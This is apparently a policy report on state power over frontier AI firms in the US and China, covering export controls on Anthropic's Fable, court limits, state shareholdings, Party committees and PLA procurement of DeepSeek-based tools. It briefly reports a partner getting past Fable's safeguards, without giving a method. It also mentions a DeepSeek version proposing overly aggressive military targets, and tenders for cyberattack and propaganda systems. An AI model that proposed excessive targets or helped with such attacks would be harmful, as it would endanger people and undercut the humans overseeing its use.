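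*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' differing accounts of what led to the letter. In David Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, that it had turned up only minor vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find the same ones, but it complied with the letter. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed Amazon's analysis of Fable, also found no risks that other available models lacked. If Sacks is right about the sequence, Anthropic could refuse the government's request only until it became an order.

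#### Was the order lawful?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about particular Chinese buyers. The letters take effect without public consultation, and the government does not publish them. Bloomberg obtained and published this one four days later.

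The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Commerce cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows Commerce to require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to shut out all foreigners.

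The larger doubt is whether letting a customer query a model counts as an export. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a shipment to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner a copy of the model's weights would easily fit this rule. But customers never receive the weights, and Commerce issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had the power.

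Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best reply, which is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Rivals can ask a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds that engineers can similarly work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners exempt finished programs. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible, since a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build hacking tools. But the letter named the models, not any kind of answer. Commerce probably could have restricted foreign employees who handled the weights, but its case for cutting off ordinary customers was weak.

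The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". This describes the effect fairly but goes too far as a legal claim. Section 3(c) limits only what officials may read into that part of the executive order, and the order leaves the departments' existing powers unchanged, so a company could not have relied on the word "voluntary".

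#### Requests without orders

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a group of trusted partners from the ban on Mythos 5. The same day OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). It had received no public order, but it had seen its main rival lose two products in an evening. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

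Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had by then agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. The informal requests continued. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied giving approvals. The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

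Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. Such requests are a particular problem for a restraint system because foreign evaluators are among the few outsiders who could tell other parties whether a firm is keeping its word. Courts also have little to review when a firm complies with a request.

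Commerce has since shown that it can regulate remote access through a published rule, though this one covers chips and not models. The rule has been in force since 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

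#### Emergency economic powers

The president could also try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets him block dealings in which foreigners have an interest once he declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury has used it to keep some cloud services from Russian customers, so it covers services more clearly than export law does. But Congress has barred presidents from using it against "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A model and its answers are arguably informational too, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, this route is even more legally doubtful than export control.

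### What limits these powers?

A firm can appeal to the Constitution whichever statute the government uses. In the 1990s the EFF, a digital rights group, used the First Amendment to challenge export controls on encryption programs and helped establish the principle that "code is speech". It now makes the same argument for AI models. The precedent is weaker than the slogan suggests, because the appeals court that ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein in 1999 withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Judges might also see less expression in a model's billions of numbers, which nobody can read, than in code that a person wrote.

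Free speech has so far helped AI firms mainly as a defence against punishment. In August 2026 the District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and penalised the company without the hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. The right to a hearing might also have helped Anthropic challenge the June letter, which left it no time to respond, though the government would have argued that the danger was urgent.

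The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so unreleased model weights probably do too. The compensation requirement makes a seizure expensive but does not prevent it. China's National Intelligence Law similarly requires the state to pay for vehicles and buildings it requisitions, but an American firm can have a court set the price.

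Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, the steel seizure case of 1952, is the leading precedent on whether a president can act without authorization from Congress. President Harry Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel during the Korean War and ordered his commerce secretary to take over the mills. Congress had passed laws, including the original Defense Production Act, that allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman had not met them. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. He returned the mills the same day.

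Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the case has become the standard test. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes. An executive order reviving Section 702 surveillance after Congress let it lapse would invite a challenge on this basis. The June letter is harder to classify, because Commerce cited a statute and the dispute is over how far it extends. Firms cannot rely on such arguments, though. Anthropic's claim that the government had violated the separation of powers was one of the few that failed in August.

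Most challenges to federal agencies rest on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or exceed an agency's authority. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. Anthropic also won under this Act. However, Congress exempted export controls from the Act's provisions on judicial review, which makes the power that the government used most forcefully against an AI firm in 2026 one of the hardest to contest. A company that receives an "is informed" letter can still argue that the letter violates the Constitution or goes wholly beyond the statute, but those cases are harder to win.

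### Deference, and cases that end early

Judges are reluctant to second-guess the government on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned in the United States. The justices gave weight to officials' predictions about what China might do, even without specific evidence of past manipulation. The court that ruled for Anthropic also accepted that it owed the government deference. It ruled against the government largely because officials' words and actions contradicted their stated fears, so a better-prepared government might have won.

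Many disputes never produce a ruling. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada who used Fable, sued on 23 June to overturn the export letter. It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes, so no judge decided whether a chat with a model is an export. In an earlier case, the State Department had been refusing a company's applications to export defence articles, but reversed its policy while the case was on appeal. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. The Apple case ended in much the same way. When the government backs down from a case it might lose, the company benefits, but the government can use the same legal theory again.

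Secret orders are even less likely to be challenged in court, because usually only the recipient knows enough to sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the government was watching them. The companies that received the directives could have proved the surveillance, but they had little to gain from an expensive legal fight on behalf of foreign customers.

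### The Chinese and American powers compared

China may soon have its own controls on foreign use of its models. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, saw signs in July that Beijing was moving towards restrictions like Washington's. The News International's *Beijing wants to curb overseas access to China's leading AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met leading companies to discuss a ban, which might apply only to future models. The table omits these controls because they were still under discussion.

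| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | A general duty to support intelligence work, plus duties to hand over data and give technical help | Separate powers over foreigners' communications, customer records, defence orders and exports; no general duty to help |
| **Approval** | The security agencies themselves, under internal procedures | The FISC for Section 702 programmes; a judge under the All Writs Act; officials alone for national security letters, defence orders and export letters |
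| **Secrecy** | Companies must keep intelligence work secret, with no known way to lift the duty | Section 702 directives are secret and national security letters usually are, but a company can challenge a gag; Anthropic could announce its export letter at once |
| **Court review** | No known procedure for contesting an intelligence demand; companies can complain to the authorities | Available for every power, but in a secret court for Section 702 and on narrow grounds for export controls |
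| **Penalty** | Up to 15 days' detention or prosecution for obstruction; fines of up to 500,000 yuan for withholding data | Contempt of court; up to a year in prison for refusing defence orders and 20 years for export violations |
| **Known refusals** | None on record under the National Intelligence Law | Yahoo lost; an unnamed company won in 2022; the government dropped its case against Apple; Anthropic refused the military's terms and won in a district court |

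The US and China can both compel an AI firm to help them, and both can keep much of that help secret. Some American penalties are heavier on paper. The two countries differ most in whether a firm that refuses can take its case to a court that may rule against the government. American firms can, and they sometimes win. But a right to sue does not stop an order from taking effect, and the ban on Fable lasted 18 days and ended without any judge ruling on it. A firm's foreign partners would have had to plan for those 18 days as if the government were in charge.

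## Who owns the firms, and does the state sit inside them?

A government that owns most of a company can direct it without an intelligence law or an export control, because it can replace the directors. Neither China nor the United States has this kind of control over its leading AI firms. The Chinese state has no recorded shares in most of the companies it calls AI champions. The US government has no known stake in any of the American developers, although it has bought into about 40 other companies since August 2025. But a government can have a director, a veto or a Party committee in a company even if it owns only a small stake.

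### State shareholdings in China's AI champions

Between 2017 and 2019, China's science ministry named 15 companies "AI National Champions" and assigned each a field, such as self-driving cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, by the legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025), compiles the state's shareholdings from annual reports and other company documents. In December 2024, the state owned an average of 6.17% of each champion.

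The average is calculated correctly, but few of the champions have a state holding close to it. Five have state shareholders: Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras (41.6%), the facial recognition firm Yitu (23.72%), the insurer Ping An (13.43%), the speech recognition firm iFlytek (13.25%) and the security software firm Qihoo 360 (0.56%). These holdings sum to 92.56, which divided by 15 companies gives an average of 6.17%. The other ten companies have no state shareholding, so the median is zero. Hikvision accounts for 45% of the total, and without it the average would fall to 3.6%.

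Cheng and Lim are inconsistent about state ownership. They write that the state owns shares in only three champions, iFlytek, Ping An and Hikvision, but their table also shows state shares in Yitu and Qihoo 360. In a footnote they describe the first three as controlled by state-backed shareholders, yet in the text they discuss iFlytek and Ping An as companies the state does not control. They also call Hikvision majority state-owned, although the state's stake is 41.6%. The main finding still holds, because most champions have no state shareholder on either count.

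A bigger limitation is that, of the nine Chinese firms in this comparison, the list includes only Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business, all of them at zero. It omits ByteDance and the four young model developers. The figures also cover only the listed parent or the main operating company, so they would not include a state shareholding in a subsidiary.

State ownership can be disputed even when the state's formal stake is zero. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns about 1% of its holding company, and a trade union committee holds the rest on behalf of employees. In 2019 Donald Clarke and the economist Christopher Balding argued that if this committee works like other Chinese trade unions, which belong to a hierarchy under Party leadership, Huawei may be state-owned in effect. Huawei replied that the union is only a vehicle for the employees' shares.

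### Who has invested in the newer developers?

Z.ai has the most visible state money of the four young developers. In March 2025 it raised at least 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) from investment arms of the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Its other backers included Alibaba, Tencent and a fund belonging to Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

Three city governments do not automatically act as one shareholder. Cheng and Lim explain that Chinese cities compete for AI companies, partly because officials' careers depend on local growth and technological progress. The people running Hangzhou's fund may care more about bringing Z.ai's jobs to the city than about what the company promises foreigners. Still, the Party appoints the leaders of all three cities and could probably get them to vote together on something it cared about.

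The largest known outside investors in Moonshot and MiniMax have been private. Alibaba reported in 2024 that it owned about 36% of Moonshot, and MiniMax's backers before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 included Alibaba, Tencent and the video game company miHoYo. DeepSeek grew without outside investors. When it became famous in early 2025, it belonged to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and others connected with his hedge fund, High-Flyer.

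On ownership alone, DeepSeek looked the most independent of the four firms and Z.ai the least. This ranking is a poor guide to how each would respond to an instruction from the Chinese government, because the government has directed firms in which it owns no stake.

### Board seats and golden shares

A minority shareholder can get a say in strategy. The state-owned phone company China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, a stake that had fallen to about 12% by 2021. The deal also gave it a director, a member of the supervisory board and a place on a new committee that advises on long-term plans, major investments and research priorities. In return, China Mobile promised iFlytek's controlling shareholders that it would not increase its stake without their consent.

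Ping An has no controlling shareholder. The chairman of Shenzhen Investment Holdings, one of its state investors, is also that company's Party secretary and sits on Ping An's board and strategy committee. Cheng and Lim think the committee has real influence, because Ping An reported that it had adopted all of the members' opinions and suggestions. But companies often make such statements in annual reports, and Ping An could also have adopted every suggestion because the committee never made an unwelcome one.

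The state can get more influence for less money with a golden share. This is a small holding, often about 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. The Party first proposed such "special management shares" in 2013 for state media companies that were being restructured. Since then, a fund controlled by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has taken small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. ByteDance says the stake affects only its services in China.

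These stakes are in subsidiaries, so Cheng and Lim's table still lists Alibaba Cloud and Tencent at zero. Including the stakes would barely change the average, because each is only 1% and the average doesn't reflect veto rights. How much a golden share matters for AI depends on what the subsidiary does. A veto in a subsidiary that only runs a video site gives the state little say over model training. If the subsidiary also trains the models or holds the licence to offer a chatbot, the state's director may have a say in those activities too. Outsiders can rarely tell how a company has divided up this work.

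Cheng and Lim suggest that the state keeps its holdings low on purpose, so that managers can move faster and the companies attract less suspicion from foreign regulators, particularly American ones. If so, the holdings are low partly because people judge Chinese companies by state ownership, which makes a low figure weaker evidence of a company's independence.

### Party committees and political seats

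The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for it to operate. By the Party's own count, 73% of private firms had such an organisation at the end of 2017. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance all have Party committees.

The rules give these committees much less power in private companies than in state-owned ones, where they discuss and decide major matters. In a private company, the committee's formal job is to promote Party policy, see that the company obeys the law, and organise the Party members on the staff. When a Party official is also a manager, colleagues may not know in which role that person is speaking. Zhang Fuping, for example, was both ByteDance's Party secretary and one of its vice-presidents.

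There is little public evidence that Party committees decide what AI companies build or release. But even a committee with no vote gives the party-state a channel for information about the company, and foreign partners have no comparable channel. Party members have a duty to the Party as well as to their employer, so a company would struggle to hide a major project from the party-state.

Founders also have their own ties to the state. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) found in *Beyond Ownership* that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private companies were serving or had served in central or local political bodies, such as people's congresses and advisory political consultative conferences. The same was true at eight of the ten largest internet companies. Milhaupt and Zheng did not assume the rest were unconnected, since some ties are informal or hidden.

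These bodies have little power. Milhaupt and Zheng think entrepreneurs join to show loyalty, to meet the officials and bankers they depend on, and perhaps to scare off local officials who want a share of the profits. Founders have also used their seats to lobby. Robin Li of Baidu pressed for rules that would help self-driving cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily, and Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than 50 proposals on the digital economy and other subjects.

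The founders of Baidu and Tencent had both left the national political bodies by the time new sessions convened in March 2023. Their departure is not a good reason to think the firms became more independent. A seat shows that a founder is on good terms with the authorities, but not who gives way when they disagree.

### Instruments or bargaining partners?

Milhaupt and Zheng argue that in China, the state has less control over state-owned companies than its shareholdings suggest, and more control over private ones. In March 2010, for example, the government ordered 78 state-owned companies to leave the property business. Nearly three years later, fewer than a quarter had done so, and many had expanded. At the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, state entities owned most of its largest shareholder but left management to private investors in return for a guaranteed minimum profit.

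Private Chinese companies depended on the state for money. In 2011, the carmaker Geely received subsidies worth more than half its net profit. In 1998, the head office of one state bank devoted 45% of its buyer's credit for the year to loans for Huawei's customers.

The state could also work through industry associations, which former ministry officials often ran. In the early 2000s, one association reviewed and approved every Chinese vitamin C producer's export prices. The AI safety commitments of 2024 also came from an industry alliance, and the vitamin case raises the question of what would have happened to a firm that declined to sign them.

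Milhaupt and Zheng conclude that no large Chinese company is truly autonomous, but they do not see private firms as mere tools of the state. They mainly argue that successful companies "capture" parts of the state, by which they mean anything from bribery to an alliance in which officials and executives come to want the same things.

Cheng and Lim put more weight on bargaining. They describe local governments attracting AI companies with subsidies and relaxed enforcement, which the companies use to launch services before national rules are in place. Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis in 2022, before China had a national law on liability for crashes, and Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024. The delivery company Meituan began flying drones in Shenzhen in 2021, two years before the national aviation authority approved the service.

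Both papers find that shareholdings explain little and that influence runs in both directions. They differ over how much room this leaves a company to decide for itself, and neither has quite enough evidence to settle the question. In Cheng and Lim's examples, officials wanted the company to succeed, so Wuhan's indulgence towards Baidu doesn't show that Baidu could refuse the central government something important. Milhaupt and Zheng's evidence is more than a decade old, and their count of political posts could also simply reflect a government inviting the richest entrepreneurs because it wants prominent people in its assemblies.

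The most useful evidence for a restraint system would be a company that kept a promise to outsiders when the party-state wanted it broken, but neither paper describes one. The closest cases are the state-owned firms that ignored the property order, which suggest that Chinese companies can resist orders even when the state owns them outright. But building flats against orders makes money, whereas holding back an AI model might cost a company a great deal, so it would have less reason to resist pressure to break its promise.

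### Washington becomes a shareholder

Private investors and founders control the American developers. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls its business. Microsoft received a 27% stake in that business when the company restructured in October 2025, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold most of the votes at its parent company. A trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors.

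Before 2025, the US government seldom bought into companies except to rescue them. But in August 2025 it acquired 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, or 9.9% of the company, and became its largest shareholder (Klaassen, 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*). Much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories.

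The government took almost no formal power in return. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *When Washington Buys Intel, It Owns You Too* quotes Intel's announcement that there would be "no Board representation or other governance or information rights". The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so its shares strengthen the existing directors against other investors. The government can buy another 5% of Intel if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business, which gives Intel a reason to keep its majority.

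Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that the Intel deal even cancelled the government's rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the profits from it. About a third of the shares were still in escrow in July 2026, to be released as Intel met targets in a Pentagon chip programme. Those targets may influence Intel more than the shares do.

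At U.S. Steel, by contrast, the US government has power over some business decisions but no direct financial stake, according to the Cato Institute's *Year America Went Kinda Socialist*. It received a golden share when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, which lets it veto plant closures, among other things. When officials began discussing stakes in AI developers a year later, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it was unclear whether they would ask for similar powers over those companies.

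The number of US government stakes in companies grew quickly. Lincicome (2026) counted 12 in February 2026, in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, and DeHaven (2026) counted 40 in October, in *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*. Both work at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes the policy. Their figures are widely used because no agency publishes an official list, as Ehsan (2026) points out in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*. The companies are in industries such as chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy, so the government has so far bought into some of the AI industry's suppliers but not into the developers themselves.

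#### Does the Intel stake give the government control?

Critics of the Intel deal disagree about whether the government got too little power or too much. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* criticizes the contract for ruling out public direction, so that the public supplies the money but the company is accountable to nobody for it. The Dispatch expects the government to pressure Intel more than before, because the government's money and Trump's reputation as a dealmaker are now at stake.

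The first complaint is right about the contract, but the events before the deal support the second. Trump had publicly called for Intel's chief executive to resign, and the administration then proposed taking a stake in return for the president's support. The government could therefore threaten Intel's leadership before it owned any of the company.

Milhaupt and Zheng recount that the same thing happened in the 2009 rescue of General Motors. The Obama administration forced out the company's chief executive in March by threatening to withhold bailout money, and acquired 60% of the shares only in June. In both cases, the government gained its shares because it already had power over the company. The Council on Foreign Relations lists other ways the government can influence companies without owning shares, including using export controls and tariffs to extract payments from particular companies,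 such as Nvidia and Apple.

A company that accepts a government investor on friendly terms cannot choose who will be in office later, and a future government could use the existing stakes differently. Progressives are already considering how the holdings might serve their own goals after the 2028 election (Mueller, 2026, *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*). Intel's contract, however, limits what a future government could do with its shares.

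### The proposed stakes in AI developers

On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay dividends to American households. Anthropic was reportedly not in talks.

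Under the plan as reported at the start of July, each leading American developer would put 5% of its shares into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). At the $1.4 trillion valuation the company sought later in the year, the stake would be worth about $70 billion. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, giving a public fund 50% of the voting shares in American AI companies, which would come close to outright control.

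None of this is known to have led to a deal. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. It said a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the CHIPS Act, which the government had used for Intel, would not cover AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

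News of the share offer came within days of the administration asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, and the timing made people suspicious of OpenAI's motives. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. If so, OpenAI was offering shares because the government already had power over its releases, much as Intel had offered shares to keep its chief executive.

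A government stake could also make the government less willing to restrain AI firms, even if it gave officials no new powers. As Axios noted, the government would have a financial interest in whether it limited a model's release. If it owned 5% of every American developer and then agreed with China to slow them all down, the public fund and every household expecting a dividend would lose money. China's city funds may already face a similar conflict of interest with Z.ai.

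### What a shareholding can tell other parties

The size of a stake is a poor guide even to the formal rights that come with it:

| Company | State's holding | Rights attached |
|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | 13.25% | A director, a supervisory board member and a place on the strategy committee |
| ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary | 1% | One of three board seats |
| Intel | 9.9% | No board seat; must vote with the board on most matters |
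| U.S. Steel | One special share with no financial stake | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions |

Suppose a restraint system refused to treat a company as a separate party if its home state owned more than 10% of it. iFlytek and Ping An would fail this test, and Huawei would pass. Alibaba, Tencent and U.S. Steel would also pass, even though the Chinese state holds golden shares in subsidiaries of the first two and the U.S. government can stop U.S. Steel from closing a plant. Intel would pass by a tenth of a percentage point. Any government that wanted its firms to qualify could sell a few shares or move its veto into a subsidiary.

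Shareholdings are still worth checking because they are among the few ties between a company and its state that outsiders can sometimes verify. A state with a large voting stake, or a veto written into the company's rules, can block decisions that need board approval, such as a merger, a move abroad or a binding promise to foreign rivals. It can do this quietly and without relying on any public law. Outsiders would therefore learn more from the company's articles of association and shareholder agreements, including those of the subsidiary that trains its models, than from the percentage the state owns.

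But documents showing no state shareholder or director would not rule out other forms of state control. Neither DeepSeek in early 2025 nor Anthropic in June 2026 had a known state shareholder, yet Anthropic had to switch off two models on the evening it received the Commerce Department's letter.

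## What do the firms do for their militaries?

In 2025, units of China's People's Liberation Army asked contractors for tools built on DeepSeek's models. OpenAI sells its models to the Pentagon. Many companies supply armies for the money and could stop, so supplying one doesn't make a company part of the state. The other parties to a restraint system would want to know whether the company chose to sell, how much it needs the customer, and whether its government could force it to continue.

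### Military-civil fusion

American officials who distrust Chinese technology companies often cite military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military technology and industry. It grew out of reforms that Deng Xiaoping began in 1978. Hu Jintao introduced the present name in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made fusion a national strategy under a central commission. Deng wanted state-owned arms makers to help the civilian economy, while Xi also wants the PLA to draw on civilian technology, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Beijing now uses the term less in public, but its goals for the arms industry look much the same.

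The Chinese state pursues military-civil fusion mainly through incentives. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for CNAS, a Washington think tank, counted more than 35 investment funds created for this purpose since 2015. Their expected total was over $68.5 billion, though some may have announced money they never raised or spent. Officials have also built industrial parks, paid for defence laboratories at universities, run prize competitions like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and opened websites where companies can see what the PLA wants to buy.

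Kania and Laskai call China's military-civil fusion "primarily aspirational". They argue that Xi gave the policy so much attention because earlier attempts had stalled. State-owned arms makers guarded their monopolies, licences were slow to get, and civilian customers often paid better. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2% of the country's private high-tech companies did any defence work, up from less than 1% in 2010. The rules also bar companies with foreign investors from getting the licences they need to take part fully. This is an obstacle for Alibaba and Baidu, whose shares trade in New York, although officials could make exceptions.

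Mike Pence and Mike Pompeo, vice-president and secretary of state in Trump's first term, both claimed that Chinese law forces companies to share technology with the military. Kania and Laskai, writing for CNAS, found no such law. The investor Peter Thiel had made a similar claim about China's constitution, but he seems to have had in mind an amendment to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only Party members and merely lists military-civil fusion among the Party's strategies. A law on fusion was in draft by 2018 but had made little progress when Kania and Laskai wrote.

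They accept that the party-state could force a company to hand over a particular technology without any law. But they argue that this would not produce a working arms industry, because a modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and officials cannot force that many companies to do good engineering. The argument fits fighter jets better than AI. A model's weights are a file that officials could take once and copy. Officials would still need skilled engineers to adapt the model and would have to come back for each new version, but they would not need thousands of willing suppliers.

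Although military-civil fusion is unfinished, Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a congressional commission that it was a "consequential component" of Beijing's plan to overtake the United States. Chinese strategists have long regarded the United States as the country with the most fusion, and have copied parts of its system.

### Who sells AI to the PLA?

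The CSET study has the best public data on the PLA's AI suppliers. McFaul and colleagues gathered 2,857 notices announcing the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. The buyer was usually the PLA and less often a state-owned arms maker. The researchers defined AI broadly enough to include drones, simulators and data processing. They sorted the notices with keyword searches and one of OpenAI's models, and a person decided whenever the two methods disagreed.

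At least one contract had been won by 1,560 organisations. The researchers looked closely only at those with two or more, and credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary disclosed one. This left 338 organisations. Close to three-quarters of them (243) were "nontraditional vendors", the study's term for companies that report no state ownership. Another 55 were universities or research institutes, and 40 were state-owned enterprises. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups.

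State-owned companies still won the most by value, with contracts recorded at $242.9 million, against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for the research institutions. Their average contract was more than four times as large. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the arms industry. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the state-owned electronics conglomerate CETC won 90. The nontraditional vendors made up about 72% of the suppliers but took 26% of the recorded value. On average, each won three contracts in two years, worth about $415,000 in total.

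Most of the 243 companies are small. Some 208 had less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest. The study profiles specialists in drones, satellite images and combat simulators, and none of the nine Chinese firms in this comparison is among them.

Vendors classed as "nontraditional" can also have ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, which sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, counts as nontraditional although two provincial governments had invested heavily in it and its founder came from a state aircraft design institute. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any vendor. Until 2021 it belonged to the partly state-owned iFlytek, and then it passed to a group of iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

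Most of these companies appear to sell willingly. The notices list 3,789 different bidders, many competing for small sums, and the study gives commercial reasons for their interest. A public contract can lead to better-paid private ones, and registered military suppliers get subsidies and prestige. But the notices don't show whether officials pressured a company to bid. They also omit companies that refused to bid, so a firm that turned the PLA down looks the same in the data as one the PLA never approached.

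The study leaves out classified contracts and lacks many notices from the first four months of 2023. In the months it can compare, May to December, notices rose by 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The rise is consistent with fusion making progress, but the researchers could not tell whether the policy caused it. They also didn't count the companies that stay out of defence work, so their figures don't confirm or refute the older estimate of 2%.

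### The PLA's use of DeepSeek

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download and run them without its permission. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on these models. Taiwan News reported that Reuters counted about a dozen such tenders in 2025. Both numbers are very small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices posted on the PLA's procurement website every day.

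Tenders, unlike contract award notices, show what the buyers want a product for. McFaul and Bresnick describe several from 2025 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. One PLA unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents and analyse flight paths. A unit in Anhui province wanted a training ground for cyberattacks that could work with DeepSeek and other large models, and another tender asked for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. A military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

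A tender doesn't prove that anyone delivered the system or that it worked. Cheung and Lau found Chinese military researchers divided over DeepSeek. Some praised it for running on modest Chinese chips, while experts at an army academy warned that one version sometimes proposed overly aggressive targets.

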